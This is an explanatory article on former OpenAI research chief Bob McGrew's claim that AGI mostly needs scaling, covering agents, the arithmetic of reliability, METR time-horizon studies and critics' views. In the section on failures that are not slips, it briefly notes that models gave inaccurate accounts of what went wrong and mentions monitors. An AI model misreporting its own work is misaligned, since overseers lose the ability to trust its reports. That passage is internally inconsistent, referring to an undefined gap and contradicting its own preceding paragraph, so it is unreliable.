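# Bob McGrew on what remains hard on the way to AGI: agents, reliability and long tasks

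## Who Bob McGrew is and why he ties agents to reasoning

Bob McGrew was chief research officer of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, until September 2024. He helped lead its research through GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, three of the language models (programs that read and write text) that set the direction of the field. After leaving, he argued publicly that researchers had already found the basic ideas needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work a person can. He said the remaining work was scaling, which means making a known method work with much more computation and data. The advance he talked about most was agents, AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. An agent could book a flight, for example, where a chatbot would only list the options.

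McGrew made almost all of his argument in three long interviews. The first was a December 2024 episode of Unsupervised Learning, a podcast from the venture capital firm Redpoint. Wallstreetcn's *Former OpenAI Chief Scientist* (2024) is a machine translation of that episode back into English, so it is usable for its substance but not its exact wording. In January 2025 he spoke to the startup incubator Y Combinator, and the language-learning site VoiceTube has automatic captions of that conversation. The fullest text is Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a transcript of a June 2025 episode of the firm's podcast Training Data.

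### Career and interests

McGrew spent a decade building products at Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and companies, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Arda Raises $232M to Make Factories Reconfigure at Software Speed* (2026). He left in 2015 with a theory that robotics would be the first real business to come out of deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on examples. To learn the subject, he taught a robot to play checkers by sight. The robot could move pieces on the board, but he concluded that he was a long way from having a product to sell. He joined OpenAI instead, in 2017 according to The Verge Today's *Former OpenAI CRO joins competitor*.

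There he worked on a robot hand that learned to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. The team bet that if it made the training environments complicated enough, the network would learn something more general than the narrow task. Meanwhile, another OpenAI team was training a network on huge amounts of experience playing the video game Dota 2, and its success strengthened the company's belief that scale was the way to better AI. In a smaller effort, Alec Radford, a researcher who liked to work alone, was training a network to guess the next word of a text, which became GPT-1. OpenAI then applied what it had learned from Dota 2 and the robot hand, using more scale and more varied data, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 followed.

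McGrew told this history to Y Combinator, and it explains much of his confidence, because he had watched one recipe work in several unrelated areas. But he tells it as someone whose approach succeeded, and his intuitions about timing have not always been right. He admits that his guess in 2015 that robotics needed about five more years was completely wrong.

Bob McGrew was OpenAI's chief research officer, though published accounts disagree about his title and when he left. *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving* (O'Brien, 2024), the Associated Press report of 25 September 2024, gives the correct title. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the departure that day. Fortune (2024) also gives the correct title, and places the departures just after the release of o1. Sequoia's written summary of its interview with McGrew calls him chief technology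 officer, but that was Mira Murati, who left at the same time. The spoken introduction to the same episode, transcribed in *OpenAI's former Head of Research, Bob McGrew*, gets his title right. Wallstreetcn's headline calls him chief scientist, a post that he assigns to two other people in the accompanying interview. The Verge Today puts his departure in November.

According to the same Verge item, he was apparently joining Murati's new company, Thinking Machines Lab, but in June 2025 he described himself as working solo. That year he started Arda, which sells AI software to manufacturers. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Former Research Chief Raises $70M to Automate Manufacturing With AI*, reported that Arda was also developing a video model that would learn from factory footage and be used to train robots. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI’s former research chief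 launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation*, reported that the company launched publicly on 20 October 2026 with $232 million in funding. Its agent reads a product's design files, works out the order of assembly and writes instructions for assembly-line workers. At the weapons maker Anduril, its first customer, basic work instructions that used to take ten hours now take 15 minutes. Engineers still review and refine each step, according to Nexithon Technologies.

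In his public remarks at the launch, McGrew talked about factories and did not repeat or revise what he had said about AGI. The June 2025 interview appears to be his last detailed statement on AGI.

He also has a financial interest in some of this. By June 2025 he was an investor in and adviser to Distyl, which builds systems that feed a company's own information to AI models, and an investor in Outtake, which sells cybersecurity agents that need very little human input. When he told Sequoia that startups are safest building around other people's models, he acknowledged that he was describing Distyl. But his investments don't explain everything he says. He also predicted that competition would drive the price of agents down towards the cost of the computing they use, which someone selling agents would not want investors to hear.

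### Why pre-training moves slowly

A language model's training starts with pre-training, the largest stage. The model takes in a stretch of text, say "she put the kettle on the", and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the text went on with "stove", the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "stove" gets a slightly higher probability next time. Repeating this over an enormous collection of text gives the model grammar, facts, and a fair amount of skill at whatever people write about.

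By late 2024 many observers thought this had stopped working. GPT-4 had been out for about a year and a half and nothing obviously bigger had replaced it. McGrew said in December that outsiders had misjudged the timing. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about a 100-fold increase in effective compute. (A separate machine summary of the episode on TubeGraph has the same figure.) Effective compute combines the amount of calculation that goes into a model with the gains from better algorithms.

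McGrew thought an algorithmic improvement of 50%, or of two or three times, was already impressive, but such gains are modest next to a factor of 100. Even if better algorithms supply a factor of three, a factor of about 33 still has to come from more chips, larger data centres and longer runs. Companies need years to build that capacity. He expected a tenfold step to arrive before any full generation, much as GPT-3.5 came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. In its summary, Wallstreetcn misreports this as a forecast that GPT-5 might be only ten times stronger than GPT-4.

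In June he gave the underlying relation. A model's intelligence, he said, is "log linear" in the compute used to train it. With *I* for intelligence, *C* for training compute, and *a* and *b* as constants, that is

*I* = *a* + *b* · log₁₀ *C*

Multiplying *C* by 100 raises *I* by 2*b*, whatever the starting point. So if one generation takes compute from 1 unit to 100, the next equal improvement takes it from 100 to 10,000, and the one after that to a million. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the formula describes the shape of the relationship but can't be used to calculate much. McGrew's point is that intelligence keeps rising with compute, but each equal improvement requires multiplying compute again.

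He also conceded a second limit, which is that the supply of text is finite. In January he said that the old methods would at some point run into a "data wall", though he found it hard to say whether the labs had already reached it. In the meantime, a lab could instead use pre-training to try out a new architecture, one that handles longer documents or costs less to run, and then put the result through the later stages of training again. He told Sequoia that a pre-training run on the largest scale occupies a whole data centre for months, and that the lab can't simply use the same building to make the next big jump.

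### Time to think

McGrew says these models lacked something people do without noticing. People can multiply two five-digit numbers, for example, but they can't answer on the spot and need a scratch pad to work it out.

Reasoning here means a model's trained ability to work through a problem in a long chain of thought, which is text it writes before it answers or acts. Multiplying 48,213 by 30,507 shows why this helps. On paper, the problem breaks into 48,213 × 30,000 = 1,446,390,000, 48,213 × 500 = 24,106,500 and 48,213 × 7 = 337,491, which add up to 1,470,833,991. A model that has to answer at once must give the leading digits before it has worked out any of these products. If it can write the products down first, it can use them in later steps.

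McGrew says there is little human thinking to train the model on, because almost nobody writes it down. Books and web pages mostly contain finished results, without the false starts and corrections that led to them. So the model had to learn which chains of thought are useful through reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published the full recipe for o1, but the basic technique is simple. The model attempts the multiplication many times, writing a different chain of thought each time, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the kinds of steps that led to 1,470,833,991 more likely and the kinds that led to other answers less likely. If splitting the second number into parts or rechecking a sum helps, the model learns to do it more often without being told to.

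A model trained this way can make good use of more time on a single question. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. OpenAI began thinking about it around 2020 and started developing reasoning in earnest in 2021. With o1, the company showed that answers improve steadily as the model does more processing, much as models improve with more training. CSET (2024), Georgetown University's centre for security and emerging technology, wrote at the time that this would add large, continuous spending on answers to the already heavy spending on training.

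McGrew saw this as a way to use more compute without waiting for new data centres. He said in December that a model that works for several hours uses roughly 10,000 times the compute of one that answers in a few seconds. That is about right, since eight hours is 9,600 times three seconds. He counts a 100-fold increase in compute as one generation, so this would be two. But training happens once and improves every later answer, while thinking time costs money on each question. He also said the model must be able to use the extra hours well. He saw no reason in principle why the method that let o1 think for minutes could not extend to hours or days. He considered this a scaling problem, by which he means very hard work on a known idea.

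He expected fast progress at first, because a new technique comes with easy improvements that nobody has yet had time to make. His example was tool use. While training o1, OpenAI's researchers already knew they wanted it to run searches or code while thinking. They needed about six months to get from o1-preview, which couldn't do this, to o3, which could. He said later improvements would be less obvious and come more slowly.

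### From long thoughts to long actions

McGrew told Y Combinator that reasoning is the ability to sustain a coherent chain of thought that makes steady progress on a problem over a long time. He bases his case for agents on this, saying that the techniques that produce reasoning "also apply to taking action".

McGrew doesn't explain the mechanism, but it is easy to infer. Suppose an agent has to book a hotel room under a price limit. It reads a page, compares it with the goal, clicks on something, and reads the next page. Each result joins the text from which the model chooses its next move, just as a partial product does in the multiplication. In both tasks, the model can lose track of the goal, or make an early mistake and build on it. Training that rewards only the chains that end correctly works against both faults, so some of the benefit should carry over to actions. o3 already does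 some of this when it uses tools, since a search in the middle of a chain of thought is an action whose result the model has to interpret.

Length also matters for a practical reason. Where engineers have built an interface that lets programs exchange data directly, a booking may take one short command. Where no such interface exists, an agent has to operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. McGrew estimated that this approach, called computer use, takes 10 or even 100 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent that loses track of its task after a few minutes can't do this work, but a model with a long, coherent chain of thought might be able to, and McGrew thought o1 had begun to provide that.

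OpenAI treated reasoning and agents as one project from early on, according to independent reporting. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* reports that the company set up an "Agents" team shortly after a breakthrough in reasoning in 2023, and did not at first distinguish reasoning models from agents. The team's work later went into o1. This confirms that the connection McGrew draws was already part of what OpenAI's researchers were aiming at, but it doesn't establish whether skill at thinking carries over to acting.

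There are reasons to expect the transfer to be partial. Reinforcement learning depends on checking results, and nobody can check whether an agent organised a conference well as quickly as a program can check a multiplication. McGrew drew a similar distinction within programming. He thought agents suited to fixing bugs or translating old COBOL software into Python, where it is clear when the job is done. In mid-2025 he saw no alternative to having people do work that called for taste or involved choices whose consequences would only show up later. Actions are also harder to undo than thoughts. A bad line in a chain of thought wastes a little computing time, while a wrong purchase or an email to the wrong person can lose money or cause embarrassment. That is why he put reliability, the share of attempts at a task that end correctly, first among the obstacles. His rule of thumb was that each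 further tenfold cut in failures takes about ten times the compute.

McGrew thinks language models, scaled-up pre-training and reasoning already provide the fundamental ideas for AGI, and that the hard work left is to scale and refine them. He considers reasoning the most important for what comes next, because a model that can think coherently for a long time can also act coherently for a long time, and enough compute should make it reliable enough to trust. He expects AGI to arrive without a clear turning point, as people stop doing more and more tasks themselves.

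## Why long tasks fail and what reliability costs

People who hand work to an agent usually want to do something else in the meantime. In a December 2024 interview published by Wallstreetcn, McGrew gave the example of leaving an agent to write code for an hour. If it makes a mistake early and drifts off task, the person comes back an hour later to nothing usable. If the agent can also buy or send things, it may do damage before anyone checks on it.

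Engineers often count reliability in nines. 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine means a tenfold cut in failures. McGrew's rule of thumb is that each one takes about ten times the compute, which he put at a year or two of work. With *q* for the share of attempts that fail and *C* for compute, the rule amounts to

*q* ∝ 1/*C*

He gave no measurements to support it.

A month later he said, according to VoiceTube's captions, that labs had previously been able to increase compute tenfold only by training bigger models, and that they could now also do it by letting a model think for longer. "It's not done by any means," he said, though he thought the path was clear. Longer thinking makes each task more expensive, so a user might pay for an extra nine of reliability on a bank transfer but not on a restaurant search.

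If the rule held exactly, the 10,000-fold increase in compute from thinking for hours instead of seconds would add four nines, enough to raise reliability from 90% to 99.999%. The rule is probably best treated as a rough guide.

### How errors add up

McGrew's interviewer, Jacob Effron, doubted that agents would easily reach 99.999%, because a task can have many steps and any of them can go wrong. McGrew didn't work through the arithmetic, but it is short. Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the whole task. Then

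chance of success = *p*ⁿ

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails a 100-step task nearly two times in three. At 99.9% per step, it finishes the same task 90% of the time, but finishes a 1,000-step task only 37% of the time. To have the same chance of success on a task ten times longer, an agent needs a per-step error rate about ten times lower.

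By McGrew's rule, that extra nine takes ten times the compute. If it comes from longer thinking, each step uses ten times as much compute and there are ten times as many steps, so the whole task uses about 100 times as much. Getting it from training avoids the increase per step, as long as the better model takes no more compute to run.

The formula gives such low odds because it treats every error as permanent. Suppose the agent notices and undoes 90% of its errors before they affect anything else. One error in 100 steps becomes one lasting error in 1,000, and the chance of finishing the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. The agent has gained a nine of reliability, from 99% to 99.9% per step, without getting any better at the steps themselves. If it catches only half its errors, the chance of finishing is 61%. But checking takes extra steps, an agent can "correct" something that was right,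 and some errors, like sending the wrong email, can't be undone.

### Working through the screen

Computer use makes tasks longer in this way. Suppose a customer is owed a refund. If the accounting software accepts commands from other programs, an agent can send one command with the invoice number and the amount. Otherwise it has to use the screen. The agent's software takes a screenshot and passes it to the model, which outputs one action, such as clicking at a certain position or typing some text. The software carries out the action and takes another screenshot. The agent repeats this loop to find the search box, open the right invoice, choose the refund option, enter the amount and confirm. It can go wrong along the way if a pop-up covers a button or two customers have the same name.

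McGrew said that controlling the mouse and keyboard takes more steps, but his estimate of 10 to 100 times as many tokens doesn't measure the increase in steps, because a model also uses tokens to read the screen. If the number of steps grew in the same proportion, a 10-step task would take 100 to 1,000 steps. If each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, the task's chance of success would fall from 99% to between 90% and 37%.

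That fits his view of computer use as a fallback. He expected companies to watch what people used it for and then build direct connections for the jobs that mattered most. He saw no technical reason to build a separate agent for each program. He thought a company such as Salesforce would do better to give the AI labs data on how people use its software, so that every general model could learn to use it.

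### Whether errors come at a constant rate

The formula assumes that the risk of error is the same at every step. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, tested a version of this assumption in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then given the same tasks to AI agents. It summarises each model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes at a stated success rate.

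Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. Its success rate then decays exponentially with task length, with a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord's proposal implies that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had measured these horizons at 15 minutes and 59 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. On this assumption, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and each additional nine of reliability divides it by ten.

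Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better at correcting their errors, though Ord pointed out that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

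He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a new analysis with an extra parameter, *k*, for how the risk changes during a task:

chance of success = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and λ sets the scale. A *k* of 1 gives a constant risk, and a lower value means the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates of *k* were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A *k* below 1 makes very long tasks look more achievable but high reliability harder. With *k* at 0.6, each extra nine of reliability divides the achievable task length by about 46, compared with ten at a constant risk. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons, which a lot of useful work requires, are deeply uncertain.

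The apparent fall in risk during a task may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. If half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes, the overall success rate is 47% at 100 minutes and 44% at 200. The extra 100 minutes seem to add little risk because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks at either length, even though the risk within each task stays constant. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't be used to distinguish this effect from a risk that really does fall during a task.

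Repeated runs can help test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, an AI should be as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as a two-hour task once. Zhao made this comparison with METR's data and found no evidence that the risk falls. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, it seemed to rise. In the newer dataset, this apparent rise depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. For example, longer tasks may be harder for AI, minute for minute, than the human times suggest. A constant failure rate remains a reasonable first approximation, but it isn't a sound basis for calculating a 99.9% horizon.

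### When one error leads to another

A controlled experiment can avoid some of these problems. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

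Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without thinking first, even the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Very large models did well with a long record that was correct, but still did worse with one full of mistakes. Pre-training may explain this, since it teaches models to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

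Thinking removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Without thinking, none of the large models tested could reliably add more than about six numbers in a single turn. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120 steps in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would mean 99.99% accuracy per step. Having a model answer several times and taking the majority answer barely helped.

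These results are good evidence for McGrew's claim that longer thinking can make models more reliable, at least at addition. They also suggest that the extra compute has to go into one connected line of thought, since having the same model vote across separate attempts helped so little. But adding numbers from a list is much simpler than real work, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks.

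Their study also helps explain an apparent conflict over how much compute reliability takes. Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, while by McGrew's rule it takes only twice as much. Ord was most likely talking about error in predicting text, which falls very slowly as models grow. The failure rate on tasks can fall much faster. Raising an agent's per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a short test, but it can then finish tasks ten times as long. That makes McGrew's rule plausible, though none of these experiments measured how much compute it takes to add a nine of reliability.

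### How long a task agents can finish

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon in 2025 at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Its February 2026 estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. In March, Cotra, who works at METR, put the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In January she had expected the best model to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low.

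The 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the 50% horizon. With a constant error rate, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of more than four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 could sometimes finish a task that takes a person two working days, but it failed one in five tasks that take about an hour. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who wants to leave an agent to work alone, though an 80% success rate is still short of 90%, the first nine of reliability.

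Horizons also give a rough check on McGrew's "year or two". METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it measured, and about every 131 days since 2023. If errors come at a constant rate, cutting failures tenfold on a task of fixed length requires a horizon ten times longer. That takes 14 to 21 months at those rates, which agrees well with McGrew's estimate. But if *k* is 0.6, the horizon has to grow 46-fold, and a nine takes two to three years.

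These estimates measure the pace of improvement more reliably than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed doubling times by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

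By early 2026, METR also had few tasks left that the best models failed. In November, it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving at work that a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A nine of reliability is hard even to define for such work, because people may disagree about what counts as a failure.

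### Failures that are not slips

METR's repeated runs suggest that many failures would recur on another attempt, whereas the arithmetic of nines assumes that failures happen by chance. When a model attempts the same task several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found such unanimous results in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent. Merlet Echavarría, in another analysis that Zhao cites, measured the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing in all of four attempts. On average, it was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas random failures at one constant rate would make it four times shorter.

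More compute may still help with some of these failures. Retrying won't help a model that misreads an instruction the same way every time, but thinking for longer might let it catch the mistake, and a better-trained model might not make it.

More compute is unlikely to fix this by itself. A second attempt has a fair chance of avoiding a random slip, but if the task's framing causes the failure, the next attempt starts with the same framing. Having the model check its own work may not help either, since its earlier account of what went wrong was inaccurate. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, the kind of training McGrew was counting on to make agents reliable. If OpenAI notices the problem, it might be able to remove it by changing what that training rewards or by using some of the compute for better monitors.

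McGrew's method could still remove a large share of the ordinary slips. Failures with a fixed cause would then make up more of the remaining errors.

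## Whether AGI still needs a fundamentally new idea

Extra compute can make agents reliable only if current methods aren't missing something essential. In June 2025 McGrew told Sequoia Capital that nothing essential was missing. He said that people looking back from 2035 for the fundamental ideas that made AI more and more intelligent will find language models built on transformers, scaled-up pre-training, and reasoning. (The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the neural network design behind nearly all current language models.) He expected models to keep improving at images, sound and video throughout that period, but didn't count that as a separate idea. He called the claim "potentially controversial" and half hoped to be wrong, because that would be more fun.

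### The view from 2020

McGrew argues mainly from history. Just after OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, he looked over the result with Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Alec Radford, and he says the plan from there was fairly obvious. More pre-training would turn GPT-3 into GPT-4, and models would learn to handle images as well as text, until one could use a computer. The company was also starting to experiment with test-time compute.

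Computer use shows how long such a plan can take. Two people worked on it at OpenAI before a group of staff left to found Anthropic. One of them went to Anthropic, which later released a computer-use model, and the other developed Operator, OpenAI's version. It took years before models could read a screen well enough for the idea to work. So McGrew tends to attribute long delays to hard engineering.

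McGrew separates getting an idea to work at all from scaling it. His example, according to VoiceTube's captions, is the image generator DALL-E. Aditya Ramesh spent 18 months to two years on it before he had a version that clearly worked. About a year in, Sutskever showed McGrew a picture meant to show a pink panda skating on ice, but McGrew could make out only some pink at the top and white at the bottom. Once a method works, its results improve predictably with compute. McGrew said language models had reached that point and were in a "pure scaling regime".

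McGrew doesn't think this makes the rest easy. According to Wallstreetcn, he said almost all the work in AI goes into making a few basic ideas work with more compute, which raises problems of hardware, data and optimisation. Much of this work is invisible from outside. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep chips as busy as before, because the chips get faster and each training run spreads over more of them. McGrew also thought new architectures were overhyped, since they often look interesting and then collapse at scale, though he would make an exception for one that held up.

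This history shows that a few well-placed people predicted about five years of progress well, which is weaker evidence about the following ten. Sutskever was in the same room in 2020 and has reached a different conclusion. McGrew's comparison with Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, also casts some doubt on his claim. He told Y Combinator that Moore's law looks like one smooth curve but is a series of short ones, because engineers found a new mechanism whenever an old one ran out. Reasoning took over from pre-training in much the same way. If the comparison holds, AI may well need another mechanism once gains from reasoning slow down, as he expected.

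Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was even more confident in 2026. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz quotes him saying of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". He included speech and image generation, which OpenAI builds on the same GPT technology. The company had just shut down its video generator, Sora, which belongs to what he called a different branch of the tech tree. He said OpenAI didn't have enough compute to pursue both, although it was continuing the Sora research for robotics. When asked whether the company might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes". A company short of compute has to choose even between good options, so the decision is weak evidence about whether AGI could do without the other branch.

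### What the critics think is missing

Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, said that December that "Pre-training as we know it will end" (The Verge, quoted in Low 2024). He compared internet text to oil, a finite resource that the industry was using up. McGrew also expected a data wall but thought reasoning was the way past it.

Sutskever's deeper objection is that models generalise much worse than people. In November 2025 he asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to imagine two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, while the other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He thought models were like a more extreme version of the first student, because labs create training tasks with the tests in mind. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research,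 this time with much bigger computers. He expected existing methods to keep improving, but not to produce a system that learns as people do.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed object that models stop learning when they go into use. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, but once a company releases the model, "the weights never change", Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast transcript. The two believe the world is far too complex for any model to learn in advance, so an agent has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

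Labs can't simply leave training switched on. Each weight contributes to many abilities, so changing the weights to fit one new example can damage what the model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton's remedy is to give each weight its own learning speed, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely move when something new comes in. The system also keeps adding units with random weights so that it doesn't run out of material for new concepts. Javed calls the problem "absolutely an algorithmic gap", and he thinks a lab couldn't add the remedy to an existing model but would have to train a new one from scratch with the new algorithms.

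If AGI needs this, McGrew is wrong. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build it, so they have as much at stake in their answer as Brockman has in his. The researcher Andrej Karpathy has given the best-known reply, according to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is "a big mistake"*. He compares language models to ghosts distilled from human writing, while Sutton wants something more like an animal that grows up through experience. Karpathy sees improving language models as a legitimate path.

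### Learning on the job

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees with Sutton that the goal is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after release. But in a 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said he was "a little confused" by the excitement about it, because he thinks language models have been moving toward it since GPT-3. He pointed to in-context learning, in which a model can pick up a new task from instructions and examples in its input without any change to its weights. Pachocki sees reinforcement learning as a way to make models better at this. He thought many of the remaining improvements would come from scale, though he also expected to need more ideas.

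An agent doing a company's accounts might find out in its first week that one customer always pays in two instalments. If it writes this down and reads the note before the next invoice, it has learned the fact for the company's purposes. This method works well for facts and explicit rules, but long periods of work are harder. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens a day gets through 25 million in 250 working days. If its context holds a million, it is full after ten days, and from then on the agent depends on how well it has chosen what to write down.

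Skills are harder to write down than facts. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they relearn by watching their feet. A written instruction to watch their feet would not have saved them the practice. Some office skills may be like this. McGrew told Sequoia that many people can give examples of what they do at work but can't describe a procedure, because they don't follow a single one.

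Programmers usually consider a codebase that nobody understands a liability, and rewriting it often takes less work than maintaining it. In mid-2025 McGrew thought people still had to be the ones who understood the code. He also wondered whether an agent could write a specification or diagram of the system detailed enough for another agent to take over and make progress. The second agent might just be the first one the next day, with an empty context. The answer would test whether notes are enough, and he wanted to see it within a couple of years.

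This is nearly the same problem as continual learning, though he didn't connect the two. Researchers could have one agent build a large program over several weeks, then give the code and notes to a fresh copy and ask both for the same new features. If the fresh copy worked as quickly and broke as little, the notes would have captured what the first agent had learned. If it kept repeating old mistakes, the notes would be missing something. Errors in the notes could also cause new ones, as errors did in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues. Thinking solved the problem there, but a model can recalculate a running total more easily than it can work out from the code alone why an earlier agent rejected a design.

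Models can also learn on the job more slowly, through regular retraining. Javed acknowledged that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already updates the weights of its autocomplete model with data from many users at once. Large batches reduce the forgetting. He objected that one person can't teach such a model something particular, because that person's examples compete with everyone else's. That limits a personal assistant, but it matters less for skills that thousands of customers need, which a lab can put into its next model. Notes and such retraining could be enough for much intellectual work, even if Sutton is right that neither is how a mind learns.

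### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

McGrew's claim also depends on how far reasoning carries over from work that a program can check to work without a clear answer. He described intelligence as a "thin" problem, meaning that an improvement in one area helps everywhere, so improving a model's maths also improves its legal reasoning. He contrasted this with a model's personality, where people have to think through in detail how the model should behave. He gave no measurements of the carry-over from maths to law, and Sutskever's example of the two students is an argument that it is small.

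Pachocki saw reason for optimism in maths problems that take a year to solve. A finished proof is easy to recognise, but nobody can check whether the first day's work went well, so a model that solves such a problem must have learned to judge unfinished work. The same judgement is useful in law or medicine. He said OpenAI had seen encouraging signs when it extended reinforcement learning to more general tasks.

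Javed's earlier claim that current systems entirely lack the skill of forming new abstractions and planning with them is now hard to defend for mathematics. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and in October 2026 posted 722 of its manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s.

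The proofs are weaker evidence against Sutton's version of the objection. He said AI can already plan in games and in maths because the rules are known. In maths, a proof checker such as Lean determines exactly what each step leads to. In most of life, an agent has to learn what its actions lead to before it can plan with them. The proofs don't count against Sutskever's point about learning efficiency either, since a model may have needed far more practice than any mathematician gets.

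It is also unclear which methods produced the proofs, because OpenAI has not released the model behind the October manuscripts or a full account of its training. Outsiders therefore can't rule out a new idea. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that modern AI's varied methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large amount of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he linked the start of groundbreaking mathematical results to a model that was better at this kind of prediction. This supports McGrew's view, though it comes from the company whose methods are in question.

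Outside maths the results are more mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to use judgement to choose goals. METR's November tests showed a similar split between checkable and open-ended work. Both findings fit the idea that training helps most where answers can be checked. They could also mean that judgement improves by the same methods, but later. If the gap in judgement stayed as wide while models got much better at checkable work, McGrew's claim would be hard to defend.

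### What would count as fundamental

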